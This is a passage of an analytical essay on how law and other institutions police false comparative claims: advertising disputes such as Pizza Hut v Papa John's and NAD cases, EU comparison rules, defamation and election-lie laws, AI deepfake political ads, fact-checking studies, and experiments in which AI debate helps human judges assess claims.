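The appeal court held that the slogan was puffery on its own. Jolly describes puffery as either a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, or a claim of superiority so vague that it is only an opinion. Nobody can measure whether a pizza is "better". But the comparisons gave the word a specific meaning. A reasonable viewer would conclude that fresh tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water make a better pizza, and there was enough evidence for the jury to find that they don't. The slogan was therefore misleading in those advertisements.

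Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the misleading message affected what anyone bought. The trial court had excluded its survey about the slogan, and two other surveys concerned taste-test advertisements that the jury had found acceptable. Pizza Hut also relied on Papa John's own market research, in which 48% of respondents thought that Papa John's had better ingredients than other national chains, but they might have formed that opinion from eating the pizza rather than from the slogan.

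A control group would have helped. Suppose 48% of people who have just seen the advertisement believe the ingredients are better, but so do 40% of similar people who haven't seen it. The advertisement then accounts for only 8 percentage points. Pizza Hut would also have needed to show that the belief mattered to people when they chose a pizza.

The puffery rule is practical, because a court can't decide which pizza tastes better. But the law assumes that no reasonable buyer relies on puffery, and the court didn't test that assumption. Papa John's had invested over $300 million in building goodwill around its slogan, presumably because it expected customers to respond. The rule also gives advertisers a reason to be vague. The wetland proposer can call the wall "yesterday's thinking" without having to defend a specific claim, but it may have to defend a prediction that the wall will crack within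 ten years.

Papa John's chose real differences that, on the jury's view of the evidence, didn't matter, whereas a proposer that compares only building costs is at least comparing something important.

### The FTC and the industry's referee

The FTC can take action against an advertiser even if no competitor sues. In its 1979 policy (16 CFR 14.15), the FTC encourages truthful comparisons because they help people choose between brands. It also tells industry bodies not to demand stronger evidence for comparisons than for claims an advertiser makes about its own product alone. A higher standard for comparisons would make it harder for advertisers to criticise a rival's product than to praise their own.

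Barigozzi and colleagues think this change in public policy may be the main reason comparative advertising became more common. They say it was negligible until the 1970s, and cite estimates for the 1980s of around 40% and up to 80% of American advertising. As with negative campaigning, the share seems to depend on the definition and the sample.

The FTC also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a rule known as substantiation. In a Lanham Act case, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the claim is false. The difference matters most when nobody has any evidence. Suppose the wall proposer claims that its wall will outlast the pumps, but nobody has studied how long either will last. The pump proposer will lose if it has to prove the claim false, but win if the wall proposer has to produce the evidence it relied on.

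Companies can also take complaints about each other's advertising to the National Advertising Division (NAD), an industry body run by BBB National Programs. NAD reviews the advertisement and recommends changes, and has a faster procedure, Fast-Track SWIFT, for single-issue disputes. AT&T used this procedure against T-Mobile's claim that customers could "save on every plan vs. the other big guys", and BBB National Programs (2025) announced that T-Mobile should drop it.

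NAD doesn't always side with the company that complains. In another case that AT&T brought, BBB National Programs (2026) reported that T-Mobile had supported some of its claims about price increases but should change or drop others. T-Mobile said it would appeal. NAD also can't compel a company to take part. When T-Mobile declined to join an inquiry into claims about its 5G network's capacity, BBB National Programs could only refer the matter to the FTC and state attorneys general.

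### What Europe requires of a comparison

Some European countries used to prohibit most comparative advertising, even when it was true. Ohly (2012), in *Advertising, Comparative*, traces the German rule to a 1931 judgment of the country's highest court. The court reasoned that nobody can be a judge in his own cause and that no trader should have to serve as a tool in a competitor's advertising. It allowed only a few narrow exceptions. French law also treated comparisons as unfair competition for a long time, though it permitted some price comparisons from 1992. English law generally allowed comparisons unless they confused buyers about who had made a product or contained false and damaging allegations. (English lawyers call the second of these injurious falsehood.)

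The first German argument is a good reason to distrust a trader's comparison, but it only weakly supports a ban, because the buyer makes the final decision and can allow for the trader's bias. The European Union adopted common rules in 1997 that allow comparisons under certain conditions. The current version, *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006), was still in force in April 2026. Article 4 lists eight conditions, and a comparison must meet all of them.

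| Condition | Example that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| It isn't misleading | "The wall is cheaper", based only on building costs |
| It compares products that meet the same need or have the same purpose | A flood wall against a garden wall |
| It objectively compares features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative, such as price | "Our wall has more character than the pumps" |
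| It doesn't discredit or denigrate a competitor | "Only a fool would buy from the pump company" |
| If a product has a protected designation of origin, it compares only products with the same designation | Champagne against another sparkling wine |
| It doesn't take unfair advantage of a competitor's reputation | A new pump brand that uses a famous rival's name mainly to borrow its prestige |
| It doesn't present a product as an imitation of one with a protected trade mark | A cheap perfume advertised as a copy of a famous one |
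| It doesn't create confusion between the advertiser and a competitor | A logo that buyers mistake for the rival's |

Ohly explains that the ban on denigration allows criticism that goes no further than necessary to inform consumers. A literal reading might rule out all criticism, since any unfavourable comparison makes the rival look worse. Under the test Ohly describes, the wall proposer could point out that the pumps will lose power in a storm, but it couldn't add a gratuitous insult. American law has no equivalent restriction on truthful advertisements.

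Other conditions prevent firms from giving buyers true and useful information. In *L'Oréal v Bellure*, the European Court of Justice held that sellers of cheap perfumes couldn't tell buyers which famous perfumes theirs smelled like. Ohly finds this hard to justify if the imitation itself is legal. He also criticises the rule on designations of origin, because comparing wines from different regions can help buyers.

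The European Court of Justice explained what "verifiable" means in *Lidl Belgium GmbH & Co. KG v Etablissementen Franz Colruyt NV* (2006). Colruyt, a Belgian supermarket chain, told its customers that a family spending €100 a week there had saved between €366 and €1,129 in 2003 compared with other supermarkets, and between €155 and €293 compared with discounters and wholesalers such as Lidl. It based these figures on a large sample of prices collected daily. Lidl objected that the advertisements didn't identify the products or their prices.

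The Court decided that Colruyt didn't have to list every product and price in the advertisement. Claims about general price levels and savings can be verifiable, but if the advertisement leaves out the details, it must tell readers where and how they can easily examine them. Readers who lack the skill to check the details must be able to have someone else do it. Correct figures don't satisfy this requirement on their own, even if the advertiser could prove them in court.

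The Court also said that an advertisement like Colruyt's may be misleading if it conceals that the comparison covers only a sample, or if it gives one range of savings for several competitors. The family in Colruyt's example spent €5,200 a year, so the range for supermarkets implies that the same shopping would have cost between 7% and 22% more at other supermarkets. A customer deciding between Colruyt and one particular supermarket couldn't tell where in that range the supermarket fell. The Court left the Belgian court to decide whether the advertisements had these faults.

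The CJEU later added in *Lidl v Vierzon Distribution* (2010) that readers must be able to identify the goods from the information in the advertisement. It also warned that a comparison based only on price may mislead if the foods differ in ways that would significantly affect people's choice and the advertisement doesn't disclose the differences.

The Directive also makes comparisons easier to challenge. Under Article 7, a court or authority can require the advertiser to produce evidence quickly, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Under Article 5, the court or authority can stop an unlawful comparison, including before publication, without proof that anyone lost money or that the advertiser was careless. Countries must offer an accelerated procedure, but each decides whether complaints go to a court or an administrative authority. Ohly found that,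 in practice, German firms often sued each other over comparisons, whereas self-regulation settled most cases in the United Kingdom.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit makes a comparison credible

Barigozzi and colleagues argue that a comparison can be more credible because it gives a rival the chance to sue. In their model, a new firm enters a market where an established firm sells a product that everyone knows is good. The new firm has private but imperfect evidence about its own product's quality. It can say nothing, run a generic advertisement that makes no checkable claim, or claim that its product is as good as the established one.

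In this model, buyers learn nothing from a generic advertisement, because it costs a bad firm no more than a good one and benefits both equally. A comparison is riskier for a bad firm than for a good one. After buyers make their purchases, the established firm gets imperfect information about the new product and decides whether to sue. If it sues, the court discovers the product's true quality, and a new firm that made a false comparison must pay damages.

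Let $G$ be what the new firm gains if buyers believe its comparison, $A$ the cost of advertising and $f$ the cost of the effort needed to make a good product. If the product is bad, the established firm detects this with probability $p$ and sues, which costs the new firm $D$ in damages and legal costs. Even a firm with good evidence about its own product has a chance $q$ of being wrong. Comparisons are credible if

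$$G \le A + pD \qquad \text{and} \qquad G \ge A + f + qpD$$

Under the first condition, a firm that knows its product is bad would lose by making the comparison, and under the second, a firm with good evidence gains from it.

Suppose a new pump maker would gain $10 million if buyers believed that its pumps were as reliable as the market leader's. The leader would detect bad pumps 60% of the time. Damages are $18 million, and each side pays its own legal costs of $2 million, so a lost case would cost the new firm $20 million. Making good pumps costs an extra $2 million, and a firm with good evidence is wrong 10% of the time. The advertisement itself costs almost nothing.

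A firm that knows its pumps are bad expects to lose 60% of $20 million, or $12 million, if it makes the comparison. That is more than it would gain, so it doesn't make the comparison. A firm with good evidence pays $2 million for quality and expects to lose another $1.2 million in court, but still comes out well ahead. Buyers can therefore infer that a firm that makes the comparison has good evidence, and they will be right about its pumps 90% of the time.

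If damages were only $8 million, a dishonest firm would expect to lose $6 million in court and gain $10 million from sales, so it would lie. Buyers could then trust a comparison only if the campaign cost at least $4 million, enough to make lying unprofitable. The higher the damages, the less an honest firm needs to spend on advertising just to convince buyers.

However, damages can also be too high. Suppose 100 firms with good evidence make comparisons. Ten have bad pumps, and the market leader detects six of them. It finds nothing wrong with the other 94 firms, though four of those also have bad pumps. When damages exceed about $47 million, a 4-in-94 chance of winning is worth more than the leader's $2 million legal costs per suit, so it sues all 94. Once damages exceed $60 million, even firms with good evidence expect to lose money, so they stop making comparisons and buyers learn nothing.

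The example also shows why court records can be misleading. With damages of $18 million, the leader sues only the six firms whose faults it has detected, and it wins every case. Someone who looked only at lawsuits would conclude that comparisons are always false, when 90% are true.

The new firm can benefit from a rival that is good at detecting faults. If the leader is more likely to catch a liar, buyers have more reason to believe a firm that risks making a comparison, and the firm needs to spend less on advertising to convince them. Barigozzi and colleagues suggest that a firm might even design its product to be easy for the rival to test. The leader would be better off if it could promise never to sue, since nobody would then believe the comparisons. But that promise isn't credible, because the leader will want the damages when it finds a fault.

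Barigozzi and colleagues say that the argument would still hold if courts made small errors, but not if the court system worked badly. They cite the award to Pizza Hut as an example of damages for comparative advertising, but omit that the appeal court reversed it. Even if the award had stood, it would have been less than 0.2% of what Papa John's had invested in the slogan. The ban on the slogan would probably have been a much stronger deterrent.

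Damages may be unnecessary if the court rules before people buy, because in an extension of the model, revealing the truth by then is enough to make comparisons credible. Before voting, a council can have engineers check an AI system's claim, which is much easier than collecting damages from the system.

### Where enforcement falls short

Courts are often too slow to police false comparisons. Pizza Hut complained to NAD in November 1997 and sued in August 1998. The trial began in October 1999 and lasted more than three weeks. The appeal court suspended the trial court's ban within weeks, before it had taken full effect, so Papa John's could keep using a slogan that a jury had found misleading. This turned out to be the right result in law, because the appeal court ruled for Papa John's in September 2000.

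In 2026, Verizon got a much faster result against T-Mobile, which was advertising that customers could save over $1,000 a year by switching to it. Verizon sued on 4 February, accusing T-Mobile of comparing its own promotional rates with Verizon's standard ones (Reuters, 2026). Judge Lewis Kaplan granted a preliminary injunction on 30 March, less than eight weeks later. *Court enjoins T-Mobile's "Save over $1000" campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that he found the claims likely to be false.

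Kaplan's reasoning helps explain the speed. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile savings claim doesn't add up, judge says* reports that he found the campaign "necessarily implies" that customers would save that much on a comparable plan, which was false because the plans weren't comparable. Courts treat a false necessary implication as a literal falsehood, so Verizon didn't need a survey to prove that consumers had drawn it. T-Mobile disagreed with the ruling, which was preliminary and didn't settle the case.

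Even a fast case can be expensive. Barigozzi and colleagues quote lawyers who warn advertisers that defending a comparison can take a lot of money and staff time. A large phone company can afford this more easily than a new firm, yet new brands seem to gain most from comparing themselves with established ones. A rich incumbent could therefore discourage a true comparison by threatening a suit it would probably lose. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a firm that drops an advertisement after a lawyer's letter leaves no court record.

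A dispute between AT&T and the National Advertising Division (NAD) shows how a rule can restrict criticism that nobody has proved false. In October 2025, AT&T ran a television advertisement that called T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads". According to its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), AT&T also said in a press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years. BBB National Programs (2025) demanded that AT&T withdraw both, because NAD's procedures forbid companies from using its findings for promotion.

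AT&T sued, arguing that the rules were largely not binding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025). In December NAD retracted its demand that AT&T pull the advertisement, and AT&T dropped the suit. MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile* reports that NAD now said the advertisement didn't break its rules.

NAD's rule is defensible, since companies may be less willing to submit to a voluntary process if their rivals can advertise the results. But the rule keeps buyers from hearing about an advertiser's record, which is useful when they can't check a claim themselves. The record needs careful interpretation, though. Sixteen corrections could mean that T-Mobile was unusually deceptive, made more claims than its competitors, or drew more complaints from them. To tell which, a buyer would need to know how many of T-Mobile's claims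 NAD had examined, how NAD had chosen them, and how competitors' claims had fared.

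## How election law and fact-checkers treat false attacks

When a phone company misstates a competitor's prices, the competitor can get a court order within weeks. An American candidate whose opponent lies about her voting record has no comparable remedy. She can sue for defamation, a false statement that damages a person's reputation, but courts have made such suits very hard for politicians to win. They have also struck down state laws that punished campaign lies directly.

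### What a candidate has to prove

The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about a newspaper advertisement. In 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King bought a page in the *New York Times* to describe how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. The advertisement contained several errors, including a claim that police had arrested King seven times, when the correct number was four. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for defamation, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed the award.

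Since then, a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or showed "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". Spite is not part of the test. Later rulings extended the test to candidates and explained that a speaker is reckless only if he seriously doubted the statement, so failing to check it isn't enough.

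Suppose the leader of the flood council is running for re-election, and her opponent says that a pump manufacturer paid for her holiday. The claim is false, but he read it in a leaflet and believed it, so she can't win damages. If he made it up, she can win damages by proving that he knew it was false. A firm trying to stop a competitor's false advertisement doesn't have to prove what the competitor believed.

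The Court reasoned that people inevitably make mistakes in a vigorous argument, and that critics who could be ruined by one would also withhold true claims that are hard to prove. The toy model shows how this can lead to worse decisions. Suppose fear of lawsuits halves the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, but also halves the share of flawed plans that rivals criticise, from 80% to 40%. A criticised plan still has a 67% chance of being flawed, so criticism remains as believable. But a council that rejects every criticised plan now makes 16 mistakes per 100 plans instead of 12, because it approves more flawed ones.

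Defamation law also protects only people and organisations. If the town held a referendum on the pumps, a false claim about the plan itself would not be defamation.

### Two states that punished campaign lies

Minnesota and Ohio went further and made some false campaign statements a crime. From 1988, Minnesota banned publishing campaign material about the effect of a ballot question if the author knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ohio had a similar law on false statements about candidates, with up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine for a first offence. Both states borrowed the test of knowledge or recklessness, known as actual malice, presumably to satisfy the courts.

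False political attacks are hard to ban in the United States, partly because of *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. The government can punish lies that amount to defamation or fraud, but the justices refused to treat every knowing lie as unprotected speech. Laws restricting political speech must also pass strict scrutiny, which means they must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

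In *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, Judge Beam (2014) applied that test to Minnesota's law. The challengers were two groups that campaigned against extra funding for schools, so the case concerned criticism of proposals rather than of people. The appeal court ruled for the challengers.

The Ohio case began in 2010, when the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel found probable cause to believe that the group had broken the law. He then lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never decided whether the accusation was false. The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the group could still challenge the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*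 (2014). Chief Judge Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*, then held the law unconstitutional. Driehaus's defamation claim also failed, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case*.

### Complaints as a campaign weapon

Anyone could file a complaint under either law, including the speaker's opponents. Beam thought most of the damage was done when the complaint was filed, because the accusation of lying gets into the news and the accused has to spend the last weeks of the campaign answering it.

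Ohio's attorney general agreed, although his office was defending the commission. He told the Supreme Court in a separate brief that campaigns timed their complaints to disrupt their opponents, and gave figures for 2001 to 2010, which Beam quotes.

| Outcome of complaint in Ohio | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commission found a violation | 90 | 18% |
| Dismissed after a hearing | 48 | 9% |
| Withdrawn or not pursued, typically after the election | 112 | 22% |
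| No probable cause | 260 | 51% |

A complaint is therefore another kind of attack ("my opponent is lying"), and most of these attacks failed. Some of the abandoned complaints may have been justified, since a candidate who has lost has little reason to continue. Ninety violations in ten years also suggest that campaigns sometimes lie. This weakens Beam's objection that Minnesota had relied on common sense instead of showing it had a serious problem.

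Complaints about false campaign statements can target a lot of speech that is true or harmless. In one Minnesota case, supporters of a $25.6 million school bond complained about 17 statements by its opponents. A judge dismissed 14 of the complaints immediately. A panel dismissed the other three after a month-long process, because the statements were true, were opinions or weren't about the effect of the vote.

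Cole also points out that a law like Ohio's fails whether officials rule before or after an election. A final decision afterwards comes too late to protect the election, while a preliminary finding beforehand punishes the speaker without proof, because voters may take it for a verdict.

These look like faults that a legislature could fix. It could let only the injured candidate complain, and require that weak cases be dismissed privately and that nothing be published until somebody has proved the statement false. Several of Cole's other objections are also about drafting. Ohio's law covered trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, and applied to businesses that only carried somebody else's message. But Beam wrote that no amount of narrowing could save Minnesota's law. It is also unclear how a careful procedure could finish before the election. The preliminary order against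 T-Mobile took less than eight weeks, which is quick for a court but would use up most of an autumn campaign.

### The danger of letting officials judge truth

In *Alvarez*, several justices worried that a government with a general power to punish falsehood would use it against unpopular people. The danger is greater in an election, because the officials who judge a statement may owe their jobs to one of the candidates.

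Political claims are also often harder to judge than a count of someone's arrests. Whether Driehaus voted for taxpayer-funded abortion depended on what the law would do and what counts as funding. Beam noted that a supposedly false claim about a ballot question is often a guess about what will happen if the measure passes. Many disputes about flood plans also involve guesses about what a plan would do.

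Defenders of such laws can reply that courts routinely judge the truth of statements in defamation suits and advertising disputes. This is a good reply for checkable claims, which are common in campaigns. A ban limited to those claims would avoid much of the difficulty with guesses, but officials would still have to decide which lies to pursue.

The courts' preferred remedy is counterspeech, answering a lie with the truth. Minnesota's lawyers objected that an answer comes too late if the lie appears in the last days of a campaign, and the trial court added that a poor campaign may not be heard over a rich one. Beam replied that if counterspeech was inadequate, the statute was inadequate too. His reply is persuasive about speed, since a penalty that arrives after the vote can't correct voters' beliefs either, but it is less persuasive about deterrence, because the prospect of a penalty might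 have stopped the lie.

### Britain's narrower ban

In the United Kingdom, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the election. Speakers have a defence if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it, whereas *Sullivan* requires the target to prove that the speaker was dishonest or reckless.

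In the May 2010 general election, Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament, kept his seat by 103 votes. His leaflets had suggested, among other things, that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, had courted the support of Muslim extremists who advocated violence. Watkins petitioned an election court. In November, two judges found that Woolas had made false statements he had no reasonable grounds to believe. They annulled the election, and Woolas was barred from the House of Commons for three years. The High Court later overturned one of the three findings because that statement concerned Watkins's political rather than personal conduct, but the other two kept the election void.

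The case counts against one American argument, since judges decided what was true and Britain's elections stayed free. It does not rebut the argument about delay. In the court's view, the constituency had a member of Parliament for six months who should not have held the seat, and nobody can know whether the leaflets changed the 52 votes that would have reversed the result. The British process also gives opponents less opportunity for tactical complaints than Ohio's did, because anyone who wants to annul a result has to petition after the election and put up money towards the costs.

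Section 106 is also much narrower than Ohio's law. The accusation against Driehaus would probably fall outside it, because a vote in a legislature is political conduct. A lie about a policy would also fall outside it. In a referendum on the flood plans, the wall's supporters would not break section 106 by saying that the pumps had failed in five other towns when they had never failed anywhere.

### Advertisements made with AI

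Campaigns can now use AI to show candidates doing things they never did. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI in the 2026 midterm campaign up to 11 October, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Sponsors had spent $137 million on them, up from less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. One advertisement depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

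Not all of that money went on deception. Researchers from the project say in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) that the uses of AI range from realistic fakes of politicians to slight touch-ups to ordinary pictures.

No general federal law requires political advertisements to disclose the use of AI, so states have written their own rules. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) cites a June 2026 count of 31 states with laws on election deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images). Of these, 28 require a label. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even if they are labelled.

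The leading case began in 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video and signed two laws against deceptive election content, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

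Judge Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that faked President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. But he struck down AB 2839, the broader of the two laws before him, which let almost anybody who received a deceptive deepfake sue over it. The law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and it applied to material that hadn't yet hurt anyone. He suggested a narrower law might survive if it covered only lies about when, where and how to vote, or if only candidates who had been harmed could sue.

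Mendez also held that California hadn't shown that fact-checking would fail. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert replied that platforms were already making large-scale use of tools such as Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. Such use shows that the tools are practical, but not that corrections reach voters before an election or affect how they vote.

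| State law | What it does | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive election deepfakes and lets recipients sue | Struck down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Requires large platforms to block or label them | Struck down in August 2025, now on appeal |
| California AB 2355 | Requires political committees to label AI advertisements | In force |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Restricts deepfakes during elections | Struck down in January 2026 |
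| Minnesota's 2023 law | Makes it a crime to share one knowingly near an election, with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result | Enforceable while lawsuits continue |
| Arizona SB 1359 | Requires labels in the 90 days before an election, except on satire | In force |

MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez found AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling didn't depend on free speech. In Hawaii, by contrast, the judge held that Act 191 restricted protected political speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026).

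Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes has survived so far for procedural reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the appeal court refused to suspend it because the challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask. In a separate suit by X, the social media company, a judge rejected X's Section 230 argument without ruling on free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

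The ban may not survive a free speech challenge, because the same appeal court held in the *281 Care* case that requiring knowledge of falsity didn't save Minnesota's earlier law. The state has a better argument this time, since a court can determine whether a candidate really said something on camera much more easily than it can determine what a school bond will do.

Arizona's approach is more likely to survive, but its penalties are tiny. National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) lists them as $10 a day for the first fifteen days and $25 a day after that. An advertiser who broke the rule for all 90 days would owe $2,025. By comparison, the group behind the advertisement about El-Sayed had spent $92,000 opposing him.

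Labels may not do much either. In North Carolina, a state senator's advertisement showed an AI version of his opponent, Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio, in poses that no human body could hold. The advertisement carried a disclaimer, but supporters still asked her why she had agreed to be filmed, according to Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026). This is only an anecdote, but it points to a general weakness of labels, which is that viewers can't tell from "Made with AI" which part of an advertisement is false. In a Republican advertisement in Texas, a synthetic version of the Democratic candidate James Talarico read out his real old tweets and also made comments he had never made, and the same label would cover both.

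Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that candidates have also begun turning to lawyers over these deepfake advertisements. Actual malice should be easier to prove than usual, because whoever fabricates a scene knows that it didn't happen. But the advertiser can reply that the scene was obviously a joke, especially if the advertisement had a label.

### Whether fact-checks change beliefs and votes

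American courts rely on counterspeech, so it matters whether corrections work. In *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire* (2015), Kim Fridkin, Patrick Kenney and Amanda Wintersieck ran an experiment in which people saw a negative advertisement with or without a fact-check. The fact-checks changed how accurate, useful and negative people thought the advertisement was. A fact-check that disputed the advertisement had more influence than one that confirmed it. Fact-checks also had more effect on people who knew more about politics and on those who disliked negative campaigning.

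The Polarization Research Lab cites this study as evidence that fact-checking effectively combats misinformation in attacks. That is fair if it refers to what people think of the advertisement, but a voter can decide it is inaccurate and still vote as its sponsor hoped.

A meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks, with about 21,000 people. On average, fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was weaker for fact-checks of campaign statements.

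Fact-checks seem to change beliefs more easily than votes. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested corrections of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. People's beliefs became more accurate, even among his supporters, but their opinion of him didn't change. Oscar Barrera and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 2,480 French voters during the 2017 presidential campaign. Marine Le Pen's misleading statements about immigration persuaded voters, and correcting them improved what voters knew but didn't reduce support for her. The researchers suspect that the corrections also drew attention to immigration, which was her strongest subject.

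Both experiments involved famous politicians whom most voters had already made up their minds about. A council with no attachment to any flood plan might respond more to corrections. The experiments also tested whether a correction hurts the person who made the false claim, but the victim of a false attack mainly wants to know whether the correction repairs the damage.

Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) suggests that correcting a false attack doesn't fully undo the damage. In three experiments, people read a damaging claim about a candidate and then a correction. They accepted the correction but still liked the candidate less than people who had never seen the claim, even when the correction came immediately.

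Some lingering suspicion can be reasonable when the checker might be wrong. Suppose rivals have criticised 16 flawed plans and 8 sound ones, as in the toy model, and an engineer checking them mistakenly clears one in ten of the flawed plans and correctly clears nine in ten of the sound ones. On average she clears 1.6 flawed plans and 7.2 sound ones, so a plan she has cleared still has an 18% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% for a plan that nobody criticised. But this can't fully explain Thorson's results, because the people in her experiments no longer believed the accusation.

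### Warning politicians that someone will check

Fact-checking may do more good by discouraging false claims than by correcting them. Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested this in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), a field experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, was active. In the months before the 2012 election, they sent a randomly chosen third of the legislators a series of letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The others received letters that didn't mention this threat or no letters.

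Fact-checkers or the press publicly questioned the accuracy of about 1% of the legislators who received warnings and nearly 3% of the others. The reduction is large relative to the low starting rate, but it amounts to only about six or seven legislators. A few more cases in the warned group would have made the result much weaker.

The experiment measured how often legislators were caught making doubtful statements, not how often they made them. The warned legislators may have checked their facts more carefully, or they may have said less and used vaguer words. Vagueness would protect them from fact-checkers as puffery protects advertisers from lawsuits. The difference matters to a council because a wall proposer might stop inventing faults in the pumps, which would make it more useful, or it might just replace "the pumps have no backup generators" with "the pumps are a gamble", which nobody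 can check.

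## Whether AI critics and debaters help judges decide

Researchers who test AI systems, unlike those who study elections, can use questions with known answers. They can therefore count how often a judge is right before and after two AI systems argue, and how often an AI critic reports a fault that isn't there.

### How a debate and a consultancy run

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems debate before a less capable judge. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win should usually tell the truth.

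*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of debate in which the judge first reads a claim about COVID-19, says whether it is true, and rates her confidence from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, one AI system then argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false. Both systems cite sources, and the judge can question either of them in each round. After the third round, the judge answers again.

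Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, as if the wall proposer addressed the council without a rival. They assign the answer so that the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time. In the version by Rahman and colleagues, the consultant makes its case, answers the judge's questions, and then presents its last evidence.

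Early experiments gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as the debaters. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had access to the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer without one. Some of the earlier benefit therefore came from debaters quoting passages that the judge hadn't read. Such quoting would still help a council, since few councillors will read three engineering plans in full.

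### Two trials with people as judges

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies in total, and GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten technologies that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only funded research into them and then lost interest. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges read the finished debate and couldn't ask the debaters questions, although they could question the consultant.

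| Trial | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both trials, but consultancy didn't. The newer trial's 16-point gain is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below 50% by chance, so its score would have tended to rise even if the debate had only made people guess again. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is also consistent with random guessing.

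Two of the other experiments provide better evidence, because their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right afterwards. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of about 10 percentage points is also closer to what Rahman and colleagues found.

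These gains are more impressive than they look. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always attacks the right answer, so the false-alarm rate is 100%. The toy model records only whether somebody objected, so in that model the criticism would carry no information. The judges in these trials must therefore have learned something from what the debaters said.

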